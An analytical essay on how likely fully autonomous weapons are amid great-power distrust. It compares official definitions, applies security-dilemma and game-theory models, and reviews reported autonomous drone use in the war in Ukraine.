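# How likely are fully autonomous weapons when the great powers distrust each other?

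## What a fully autonomous weapon is, and the claim that rivalry makes one likely

A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots", while diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapon systems. Diplomats have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Many writers expect the major military powers to build these weapons whatever the talks produce, because no power can rely on the others to abstain. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as a fully autonomous weapon, which governments disagree about.

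### One attack, step by step

When an army sends an armed drone to destroy a tank behind enemy lines, a person or a machine has to search the area, identify a shape on a sensor as a tank, select it as the target, approve the attack, and strike.

With a semi-autonomous weapon, a human selects the targets. A drone of this kind may fly itself, flag shapes that look like tanks, and steer itself to a target, but it attacks only what the operator has marked. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 drone raid on airfields deep inside Russia, worked roughly this way. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, while onboard software let each drone correct its path after losing the radio signal.

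Under supervised autonomy, the software selects the tank and the attack goes ahead unless a watching human stops it. The operator can use this veto well only with a clear view of the scene and enough time to act. With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody approves the strike or stands by to stop it, so the last human decision is to launch the weapon. Military writers describe the three arrangements as a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

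Even in the last case, people make many of the choices. Before launch they decide which category of target the weapon may attack, build the profile its software will match against, and set how close a match must be. The weapon then determines whether a particular object belongs to that category, a step Sari (2026) calls "individuation" in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. This step matters because, as Sari points out in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a commander may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the vehicle in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

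The line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous is blurry in practice. US policy lets the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon select either a single target, such as a tank, or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security gives the example of a swarm (a group of drones that coordinate with each other) launched at a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, US policy does not make clear whether a human still selected the targets.

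### Three definitions

The US definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The full wording, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so an "autonomous weapon" in a Pentagon document may well have a human watching it. The 2012 version said "human operator". The revision deleted "human", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, but this makes little difference because the directive defines an operator as a person.

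The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same core definition. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general profile, such as a shape or a radar signature, so the person who switched it on does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. It does not need to use artificial intelligence. A land mine counts as a crude autonomous weapon under this definition, whereas the US directive excludes mines.

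China's position is far narrower. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the UN talks, divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
- nobody can terminate it once it has started;
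- it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its own capabilities beyond what humans expected.

The paper proposes a ban on weapons with all five traits. Acceptable weapons may have "a high degree of autonomy", provided that humans can suspend them at any time and that they comply with the laws of war. Lawfare reported that an earlier Chinese paper used the same five traits to describe lethal autonomous weapons in general. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), found the test unchanged in China's contributions through 2025. He argues that it leaves out a wide range of weapons, many of which China is developing. His argument is hard to dispute, since a drone that hunts and kills soldiers on its own would pass as acceptable if it had a working off switch and could tell soldiers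 from civilians.

Delegates in Geneva have argued over whether the definition should include the word "identify". The chair's draft dropped it in May 2025 and restored it that December, and by June 2026 the draft described a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The word matters because if a weapon must do all three unaided to count, a government might avoid the definition by giving a human a token part in one of them. Sari would go back to "select and engage" partly for this reason.

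### Weapons that already fit

Some specialists say that fully autonomous weapons have existed for decades, and on the plain wording of the definitions they have a case.

Mines are the oldest example, and close-in guns on warships are a more sophisticated one. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. According to Sari, the gun searches for targets, detects them, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit, without operator input during the engagement. A crew member can normally interrupt it, which makes this supervised autonomy.

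The Israeli Harpy goes further, because an operator can launch it without knowing where any target is. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. The Harpy detects radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of enemy air-defence signals, and dives into the radar if they match. It breaks off the attack if the radar goes silent. The Harpy dates from the early 1990s, and the Congressional Research Service (2025), the US Congress's research arm, lists Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as reported buyers.

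The three definitions sort these weapons quite differently. The last column applies China's five traits as the 2022 paper words them.

| Weapon | US directive | ICRC | China's "unacceptable" class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a target a human chose | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | No: a human selects the target |
| Land mine | Outside the directive | Autonomous | No: it does not learn |
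| Phalanx | Autonomous, with supervision | Autonomous | No: the crew can stop it |
| Harpy | Arguably autonomous | Autonomous | No: it attacks only radars and does not learn |

Neither the ICRC's definition nor China's helps much in judging future risk. Autonomous weapons are certain under the ICRC's definition, while their probability is close to zero under China's, because few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that attacked regardless of the target.

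The usual reply to the "decades" argument is that the older weapons select from a very narrow range of targets. An active air-defence radar is a military object by its nature and can be identified by its signal. An incoming missile is hard to confuse with anything civilian. The ICRC reports that armed forces still typically use autonomous weapons against objects of this sort, mostly where civilians are absent, and that a human supervises almost all of them in real time. The software in newer designs has a harder task. The Israeli SPICE-250 bomb has a mode that learns what types of target look like and matches camera images against them, so it uses appearance as a proxy for the facts that make an object a lawful target. The Harpy shows that states will field a weapon that picks its own target, but we can infer much less from it about whether they would trust one to pick out a person in a town.

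### Four meanings of "likely"

Forecasts about these weapons often run together four separate claims.

The weakest claim is that the capability exists. The Harpy shows that it does for radar targets. For other targets, the best-known case is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

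A stronger claim is that armed forces will field weapons with a fully autonomous mode that is normally switched off. Something close to this has already happened. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by Anduril, a US defence company, can carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having a supervisor who can step in, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still make the final decision on each target. The drones could therefore be autonomous weapons, but their design and operating procedures keep them semi-autonomous, and procedures can change much faster than aircraft.

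There is little evidence that fully autonomous weapons are routinely used against people. A 2021 UN report described Libyan government forces using a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, to attack retreating fighters with no data link between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously, but its manufacturer disputes this. As of early 2025, US defence officials had not verified claims that such weapons had been used in Ukraine. Even if all these reports are accurate, they describe scattered episodes, and the ICRC still describes normal practice as the use of supervised weapons against objects rather than people.

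The strongest claim is that states will remove human approval from their doctrine, so that commanders no longer expect anyone to confirm a target. US policy does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), though a Pentagon directive subjects them to senior review. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive ones, but adds that the Pentagon has never directly said so. A White House memorandum in 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

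Evidence for the weaker claims does not support the stronger ones. A drone's software may enable it to attack without approval, but whether an army lets it do so, against whom and how often depends on law, habit and confidence in the machine.

### The argument from rivalry

The best-known early statement of the pessimistic case is the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced at a conference in Buenos Aires in July. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed by then, along with over 11,000 other people. The signatories meant weapons such as armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet set criteria, and they thought these feasible "within years, not decades". If any major military power pushed ahead, they wrote, a global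 arms race was "virtually inevitable", largely because the weapons would be cheap. They expected autonomous weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", since every significant power could mass-produce them without rare or expensive raw materials.

The signatories' prediction was conditional. They wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control (a disputed standard for how much a person must know and decide before an attack), and they cited the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and blinding lasers as precedents. But they did not explain how anyone would check such a ban, and their own point that the weapons would be cheap makes the problem worse, because inspectors have little to look for when a weapon is made from common parts.

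Later pessimists keep the arms race and give up on the ban. Set out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. Weapons that select and attack targets by themselves give a military advantage over weapons that wait for a human.
2. No major power can trust its rivals to go without them.
3. States cannot check whether others are complying with a ban.
4. Restraints at home, such as law, military policy and public opinion, are too weak to hold a government back alone.

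Therefore the major powers will build and use fully autonomous weapons.

The argument supports the claim that rivals will build fully autonomous weapons more easily than the claim that they will use them. A government that fears a rival's autonomous drones can develop its own and keep the autonomous mode switched off until it needs it in a war. All four premises would then hold, but the result would be only an optional mode. The argument supports routine use against people, or a change of doctrine, only if the advantage in the first premise is large and comes from removing the human altogether. That advantage has to be measured against supervised autonomy, not against a remote-controlled drone. If an army can keep a supervisor without losing much speed or reach, the argument supports only supervised weapons. The most obvious case where an army can't do this is a battlefield without reliable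 communications, which is where the Congressional Research Service says the benefit is expected.

Mako observes that the major powers disclose little about the weapons they are building or how they review them. Checking compliance with a ban therefore depends mainly on each state's assessment of itself.

The evidence on domestic restraint is mixed. In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon is also weaker than requiring them to do so.

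The remaining factor is trust. US defence officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop fully autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Taken literally, this means the United States won't develop them first. If every power held the same position and believed the others, none would start. But they might all start because of a rumour, or because one of them mistook a rival's supervised drone for a fully autonomous weapon. Political scientists call this problem a security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes another less safe and leads it to respond.

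## How distrust alone can lead two states to build weapons neither wants

The standard account of the security dilemma, political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises, so each has to look after its own safety. A householder can do this by putting bars on the windows, which doesn't threaten the neighbours. States have fewer harmless options. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. He overlooked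 how vulnerable Germany's own trade and colonies were to the British fleet, which was obvious to the Germans.

Two governments may arm even if both are content with things as they are, partly because a leader who wants peace cannot commit a successor to it.

### When defence looks like attack

Jervis argues that how severe the dilemma becomes depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether arming for defence looks different from arming for attack.

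If defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, the dilemma almost disappears. A country that builds forts makes itself safer without threatening its neighbours, and peaceful governments can recognise each other by what they buy. They get a warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons, and they can agree to ban those mainly useful to an attacker. If the two kinds look the same, a peaceful state buys the same arms as an aggressor and its neighbours have to guess. The worst case is when attack also has the advantage, because even a peaceful state is then tempted to strike first. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this. The fault lay partly in its leaders' belief that attack had the advantage, when the technology of the time actually favoured defence.

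Few weapons are purely defensive. Jervis classed a weapon as defensive if it can keep an enemy out without being able to enter the enemy's territory. Forts meet this definition, while weapons that rely on surprise almost never do. Weapons with limited mobility are hard to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles, for example, seem defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them, because they covered the battlefield.

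It is just as hard to tell whether many autonomous weapons are for attack or defence. The Phalanx gun fires only at what comes towards it, but the ship that carries it can sail anywhere. The Harpy destroys air-defence radars, which an attacker would want to do before sending in bombers, but a country under invasion could also use it against the radars that protect the invading army. A rival who sees a drone also cannot tell whether it waits for human approval, because drones that wait and drones that don't may have the same airframe, sensors and warhead, and differ only in their software. This also makes inspection difficult.

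Military planners have another reason to fear the worst about a new technology: they don't know what it will do. Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, separated doubt about how a rival will use AI from doubt about how powerful the rival's AI will become. In the 1930s every major power knew roughly what aircraft and mechanised artillery could do, but nobody knew how an army would use them in battle until Germany overran Poland and France. Meserole suggested that armed forces could reduce doubt about use by showing what they have, as China's navy did when it tested a fleet of more than 50 drones in public. Such displays may help with tactics, but they help much less with autonomy, because spectators cannot see who, if anyone, would approve an attack.

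### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Whether better information or more trust could stop two states from arming depends on what each of them wants most. Jervis compared two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building weapons whether or not the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual building. In a trust dilemma, usually called a stag hunt in game theory, each side most wants mutual restraint but will build if it doubts that the other will hold back.

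The numbers below are invented. They show how much a state values each outcome.

| Outcome for a state | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It builds alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both build | 1 | 1 |
| It alone holds back | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a state in the trust dilemma thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and building is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding back is better when 4*p* is greater than 1 + 2*p*, so the state needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will hold back.

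A government needs much more confidence in its rival's restraint if being the only one to abstain would be a disaster. If the 0 in the last row is changed to −5, holding back is worth 4*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 9*p* − 5. This beats 1 + 2*p* only when *p* is above 6/7, or about 86%. A government that was 80% sure of its rival's restraint would now build, although it still likes mutual restraint best and has not become more aggressive.

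In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is again worth 4*p*, but building is worth 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Building is worth exactly 1 more whatever *p* is, so a state does better by building even if it is certain its rival will hold back. But Jervis notes that if the same two states play the game repeatedly with no fixed end, each may hold back now to keep the other cooperating later. This works only if each can find out what the other did in the previous round.

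The two columns differ only in the value of building alone, which is a matter of degree. If building alone were worth 3.9 instead of 3, the state would still be in a trust dilemma, but it would need to be about 91% confident that the other state would hold back before holding back itself. A government could easily mistake that situation for a prisoner's dilemma.

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the strongest force behind the security dilemma. This fear was central to the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive even if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. A state with a margin of safety can wait to see what its rival does before responding, but a state without one has to act on a guess. The pressure to build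 autonomous weapons therefore depends heavily on how quickly a country that had abstained could catch up.

### How a few aggressive states can tip the rest

The calculation above took a state's confidence as given. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) examines what happens when each government knows how much it wants weapons but can only guess how much its rival does, and knows that the rival is guessing too.

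In the model, two states decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. A state that holds back while the other builds loses an amount *d*. Each state's cost of building, *c*, may be financial, political or moral, and only that state knows it. Building alone also brings a small bonus. A few governments have a cost lower than the bonus, so they build regardless of what they expect the rival to do. The rest face a trust dilemma.

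Governments that always build may be very rare, but the chance of facing one leads governments that are almost as keen to build as a precaution. Slightly more reluctant governments expect this and build too, as do still more reluctant ones in turn. Baliga and Sjöström worked out when this process reaches every government. Let *F(c)* be the probability that a rival's cost of building is no higher than *c*, and let *d* be the loss from being left behind. If *F(c)* × *d* is at least as large as *c* at every level of cost, the only equilibrium (a set of choices that no state would want to change alone) is one where every government builds. Suppose, for example, that *d* is 10 and building costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. A government with a cost of 4 that expects every keener rival to build faces a 50% chance of being left behind. It would lose 5 on average by holding back, which is more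 than its cost of building, so it builds.

In this model, governments race to arm even though they all reason perfectly, whereas Jervis had suspected that such spirals happen partly because leaders do not understand them.

A toy model, simpler than theirs and with invented numbers, illustrates how fear spreads. Suppose 5% of states always build weapons. Each of the others holds back only if its confidence that its rival will hold back exceeds a threshold, which is low for trusting states and high for nervous ones. No state knows which kind of rival it faces.

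If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and states start with the most hopeful belief possible, that all but the aggressive 5% will hold back, their confidence is 0.95. States with thresholds above 0.95 still build, which lowers the share holding back to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. States with thresholds between 0.90 and 0.95 then build too, leaving about 0.86. The share keeps shrinking by a twentieth at each step, toward 0. These are steps of reasoning, so a government could go through them before any state had built anything. If 1% of states are aggressive instead of 5%, the share falls more slowly but still approaches 0.

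If the thresholds instead range from 0 to 0.8, a confidence of 0.95 is more than any of these states needs, so they all hold back and restraint can stay at 95%. The number of aggressive states is the same as before, but the outcome differs because none of the other states is nervous enough to need near-certainty.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, there are two ways to stop fear from spreading. One is for everyone to know what one of the two governments wants. If that government is not among the few aggressors, fear does not build and both sides can usually hold back, so it may be enough for one side to be transparent.

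They can also talk, which is more surprising. Each government in this version first sends a message, "dove" or "hawk", and then decides whether to build. The message costs nothing and binds nobody. Since every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, one might expect them all to say "dove" and none to believe it. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which the messages are still informative, because governments use them differently:

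- Reluctant governments, the great majority, say "dove" and mean it.
- Governments that are set on building, or nearly so, also say "dove", because they want the rival to stay unarmed.
- Fairly tough governments, which mainly want to do whatever the rival does, say "hawk".

If both governments say "hawk", both hold back, because the message shows that neither is set on building. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both build. If both say "dove", they hold back unless one of them was lying. Saying "hawk" suits the fairly tough governments because both sides will then do the same thing, so neither has to guess. It also helps everybody else, because fear had spread from the aggressors to the reluctant majority through these fairly tough governments, which have now identified themselves. A reluctant government that hears "dove" knows that its rival is either reluctant too or one of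 the few aggressors. If aggressors are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from 100% to almost zero.

This result shows only that talk can work, because the same model has another equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages and race. Talk is also useless if the two states are really in a prisoner's dilemma, and it cannot remove the fear of false alarms from faulty warning systems. Real diplomats probably would not follow the hawk-and-dove pattern exactly. But the model refutes the common claim that talks between distrustful powers must be pointless because no one can enforce what they agree.

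### A simulated race in autonomous systems

The models so far could apply to any weapon. *Modelling a race for autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), a master's thesis written at the Dutch research institute TNO, simulates a race in autonomous military systems between two fictitious countries, a rich leading power and a poorer rival with a faster-growing economy. The leader starts with more and better systems, but its stricter ethical standards mean it needs more people to operate them. Each country estimates the other's arsenal, with an error of up to 25% either way, and orders more systems when it falls short of the superiority it wants.

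Wilmes ran the model 5,000 times, each time simulating 30 years from a different combination of starting values. A run counted as an arms race if either country's military spending, as a share of its economy, rose by more than half within five years.

About 40% of the runs produced a race, and both countries took part in roughly four-fifths of these. Races were more common when the countries reacted quickly to each other, and when the rival began with weak forces but improved its AI fast. The leader came out ahead in half of the runs without a race, but in only about a quarter of the runs with one.

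Wilmes then capped autonomy at the level where a machine proposes an action but needs human approval to carry it out, which would rule out both supervised and full autonomy. The share of runs with a race fell from 40% to 24% when the cap applied from the start, to 30% when it came halfway through, and to 32% when it came only after a country had passed the limit. Countries kept competing under the cap by buying more weapons once they could no longer compete on quality.

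Across all runs, the leading power wins about 40% of the time, both with no cap and with a cap from the start. These figures don't really support the thesis's conclusion that a cap is a bad deal for the leader. With a cap, the leader won only 10% to 15% of the races that still took place, but a cap also makes races rarer, and the leader does much better when there is no race.

The 40% frequency of races is not a forecast, because Wilmes drew the starting values evenly from wide ranges, many of them estimates, so plausible and implausible worlds count equally. In two-thirds of the races, at least one country spent more than 46% of its GDP on defence, a level Wilmes herself treats as extreme. The thesis uses the United States and China as its motivating example, but the rival in the model starts with an economy of at most $2 trillion, far smaller than China's. The cap works only because the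 model assumes both countries obey it.

A deeper problem is that the simulated countries cannot negotiate, trade or fight, and can respond to a rival's arsenal mainly by enlarging their own. Wilmes built the security dilemma into the model, so the results cannot show that real states are in one. The finding about reaction times is more useful. It fits Jervis's view that states with time to wait are less dangerous to each other, and suggests that slowing procurement decisions could prevent some races even if the distrust remained.

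### Do worst-case assumptions fulfil themselves?

Critics of the pessimistic argument say it helps cause what it predicts. If advisers tell a government that its rival is certain to build autonomous weapons, the government becomes less confident that the rival will hold back, and in a trust dilemma that gives it good reason to build. The rival sees this and draws the same conclusion, so each side ends up with evidence that it was right about the other.

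Jervis found an example in a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did. If both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money for nothing, but that was much better than letting Russia build alone, so the memorandum favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

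Similar habits may exist today. Jackson argues in *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China* that the security bureaucracies of both the United States and China encourage mistrust and pessimistic assumptions. He recommends that officials consider how their own actions look from the other side. Abbe (2026) agrees that US officials need to do this but warns that it can make conflict worse. American observers tend to project their own way of thinking onto China, while Chinese observers tend to see the United States as an adversary. An official who imagines the rival's view with either bias may end up more alarmed.

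The objection holds in some versions of the toy model. Suppose 5% of states still always build, but every other state needs 86% confidence that others will hold back before it does so itself, as in the harsher version of the worked example. If these states all expect 95% of states to hold back, 95% will. If they expect only 80% to hold back, every state will build. Only their expectations differ between the two cases, so here the worst-case assumption does fulfil itself.

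But hopeful expectations don't always help. When thresholds ranged from 0 to 1, restraint collapsed even though everyone began with the most optimistic belief available. In a prisoner's dilemma, expectations make no difference. Sometimes the pessimists are also right about the rival. Baliga and Sjöström recall the naval agreement of 1935, in which Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's. The British thought trusting Hitler was a risk worth taking, but he never meant to keep the agreement.

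The objection therefore counts against the view that a race is inevitable because everyone expects one, but it does not show that a government should assume its rival will abstain. A safer course is to reduce the harm a state suffers if it abstains and its rival does not. In the worked example, raising the payoff for abstaining alone from −5 to 0 lowers the required confidence from 86% to 50%. Good defences against autonomous drones might raise that payoff. Keeping an autonomous mode in reserve, ready to switch on, might also raise it, but a rival may not be able to tell a reserve from a plan to attack.

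### Which game the great powers are playing

The most direct way to find out how states rank the outcomes would be to ask their decision-makers. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous 1985) tried this for the nuclear arms race, using survey data from the US Senate and from stand-ins for the Soviet political elite. The results suggested what Plous called a perceptual dilemma, in which each superpower most preferred that both disarm but believed that the other most wanted to arm alone. This is close to a trust dilemma that both sides mistake for a prisoner's dilemma. The use of stand-ins is an obvious weakness, and politicians may claim to be more peaceful than they are. In *The Nuclear Arms Race*, Plous (1993) also accepted that the two countries' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, though he thought that newer evidence pointed elsewhere.

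Writers on autonomous weapons have mostly assumed what states prefer. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, presents the weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. In its scenario, a defence minister's best outcome is to build while the rival holds back, because this brings a decisive air advantage and domestic prestige. But a language model wrote the scenario to fit that game, so it is not evidence of what real ministers prefer. The researchers also found that a risk involving several actors could, on average, fit about three different games.

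*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two powers deciding whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The same two powers can be forced into a race or face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to building alone. Which situation they face depends on how much they fear losing control of the technology compared with how much they would gain by winning. This result only partly applies to weapons. Uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten both sides, while an autonomous drone that hits the wrong target is a much smaller shared danger, unless it starts a war between nuclear powers.

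Official statements also don't show whether a government is in a trust dilemma. US officials have said that the United States may have to follow its competitors. A government in a trust dilemma would say this, but in Baliga and Sjöström's model, so would a government that had already decided to build and wanted its rivals to wait. In Duck of Minerva's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*, Jackson doubts whether either China's or the United States' intentions are defensive.

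A spiral also requires that arming by one side makes the other more likely to arm. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that toughness by one side provokes toughness from the other when conflict would do little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, toughness tends to make the other side back down. Autonomous weapons could make a small conflict less harmful by putting fewer soldiers at risk. A war between nuclear powers would still be ruinous, so the spiral is more plausible for border clashes and proxy wars than for all-out war.

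On balance, the evidence suggests that developing the software and keeping it in reserve resembles a prisoner's dilemma. The software is fairly cheap and easy to hide, and a government would probably want it even if it were sure that its rivals had none. Deploying weapons that routinely attack people without human approval looks more like a trust dilemma, because a government has its own reasons to avoid this, such as accidents, unintended escalation and the loss of command over its own forces. Trust could make a real difference to the decision to deploy, provided that removing the human brings only a modest advantage in battle. In the worked example, no amount of trust is enough once building alone is worth more than 4.

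## Why jamming, speed and a shortage of operators favour machine decisions

In war, jammers cut an army's radio links, incoming weapons leave it seconds to respond, and it runs short of trained pilots. These problems give it reasons to let machines make more decisions, whatever it expects its enemy to build and even if it trusts every government it is not fighting. The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of how far these pressures push armies towards fully autonomous weapons, and of how much armies can gain from automation while a human still picks the target.

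### Jamming and the last kilometre

The pilot of a typical small attack drone watches video from its camera and steers it into the target by radio. A jammer drowns out the signal with noise on the same frequencies. The link tends to fail as the drone nears its target, when it is low, far from its pilot and close to the enemy's jammers.

The usual remedy for jamming still leaves the choice of target to the pilot, who finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the vehicle on video and steers the drone into it, even if the pilot's video cuts out. The software flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press's *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. The Kyiv Independent compares the technique to focus tracking in a digital camera. A drone with this software is a semi-autonomous weapon. Ukrainian developers make the software as a stand-alone product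 that fits many kinds of drone, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, so an army can upgrade the drones it already has.

The most quoted figures on its effect come from Kateryna Bondar, who wrote that report. She is a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80% (Breaking Defense, 2025). At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need fewer than one and a half drones per hit instead of nearly seven. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes such software, reports a rise from 20% to 80% in one brigade. The company has a product to sell, and some of the difference may reflect which pilots and missions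 got the new equipment first, but even half the improvement would more than double the hit rate.

All of this gain comes with a human still selecting the target, so accuracy would justify removing the pilot only if a fully autonomous drone did better than 70–80%, rather than just better than 10–20%.

Russia has adopted the same remedy on a large scale. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes the Molniya, a foam-and-plywood attack drone that volunteers first built in garages for about $300. Once the operator locks on to a target, the software follows a moving shape that stands out from its background and finishes the attack if the link fails. The software cannot tell what kind of vehicle the shape is. All the mass-produced versions now have basic AI functions. Bondar cites a Russian news site that reported about 2,200 Molniya-2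 launches in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 for the Lancet, a more sophisticated loitering munition that costs around $50,000.

Claims about the Lancet show why manufacturers' accounts need checking. Its maker publicised a strike on a fast Ukrainian naval drone, and reports said the Lancet had used advanced guidance in its final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human was steering.

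### Drones with no radio

Software that finds its own target is a much bigger step. In March 2025, Bondar said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a US research group, wrote in June that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. By April 2026, Bondar had concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat.

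She bases her case largely on the drones' hardware. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, through which an operator could have controlled them. Those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system, but did have an Nvidia computer, which reportedly ran image-recognition software. A drone like this has no control signal to jam, but nobody can confirm its target or call it back.

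A drone without a modem could be searching for its own targets, or it could be flying to coordinates that someone entered before launch. The recognition software makes a search more likely. In May 2025, seven V2Us are widely reported to have left their planned route after detecting a cluster of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. This incident is weaker evidence, because V2Us still carried modems a month later and an operator could have redirected them.

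The best-documented case is a strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reconstructs it from interviews and wreckage. Russian operators programmed a drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Ukrainian officers and drone experts say that the drone selected its exact target, most likely propane tanks, by itself once it was close. It crashed into a wall and killed three people, including a 19-year-old student. The onboard computer was not encrypted, so Ukrainian investigators could examine the terrain images it used for navigation and code showing what it had been trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that other recovered drones contained one of its computers, which supports the claim about hardware, but the account of the software comes from the Ukrainian side.

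Even if that account is entirely correct, people chose the petrol station. The drone was semi-autonomous if the station was the target, since the software only picked the aim point, but fully autonomous if the target was the tanks. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop, which is true only if the tanks were the target.

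Jamming may now be causing Russian drones over Kyiv to choose their own targets. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said on 2 December 2026 that electronic warfare was forcing the drones to select targets with onboard systems, according to NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). In a Financial Times report, which *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей на базі* (2026) summarises in Ukrainian, he said that under the standard program a jammed drone keeps looking for a target for as long as it has fuel. Under another program, it strikes wherever it is, without selecting a target.

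24 Канал's *Майже всі летіли на Київ* (2026) reported that Ukraine's Air Force counted 35 jet-powered attack drones that day, nearly all heading towards Kyiv. It is unclear how many of them picked their own targets. Kryzhanivska writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, using small computers that cost about $100. She also reports that analysts think Russia is flying drones by day, when they are less effective, to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

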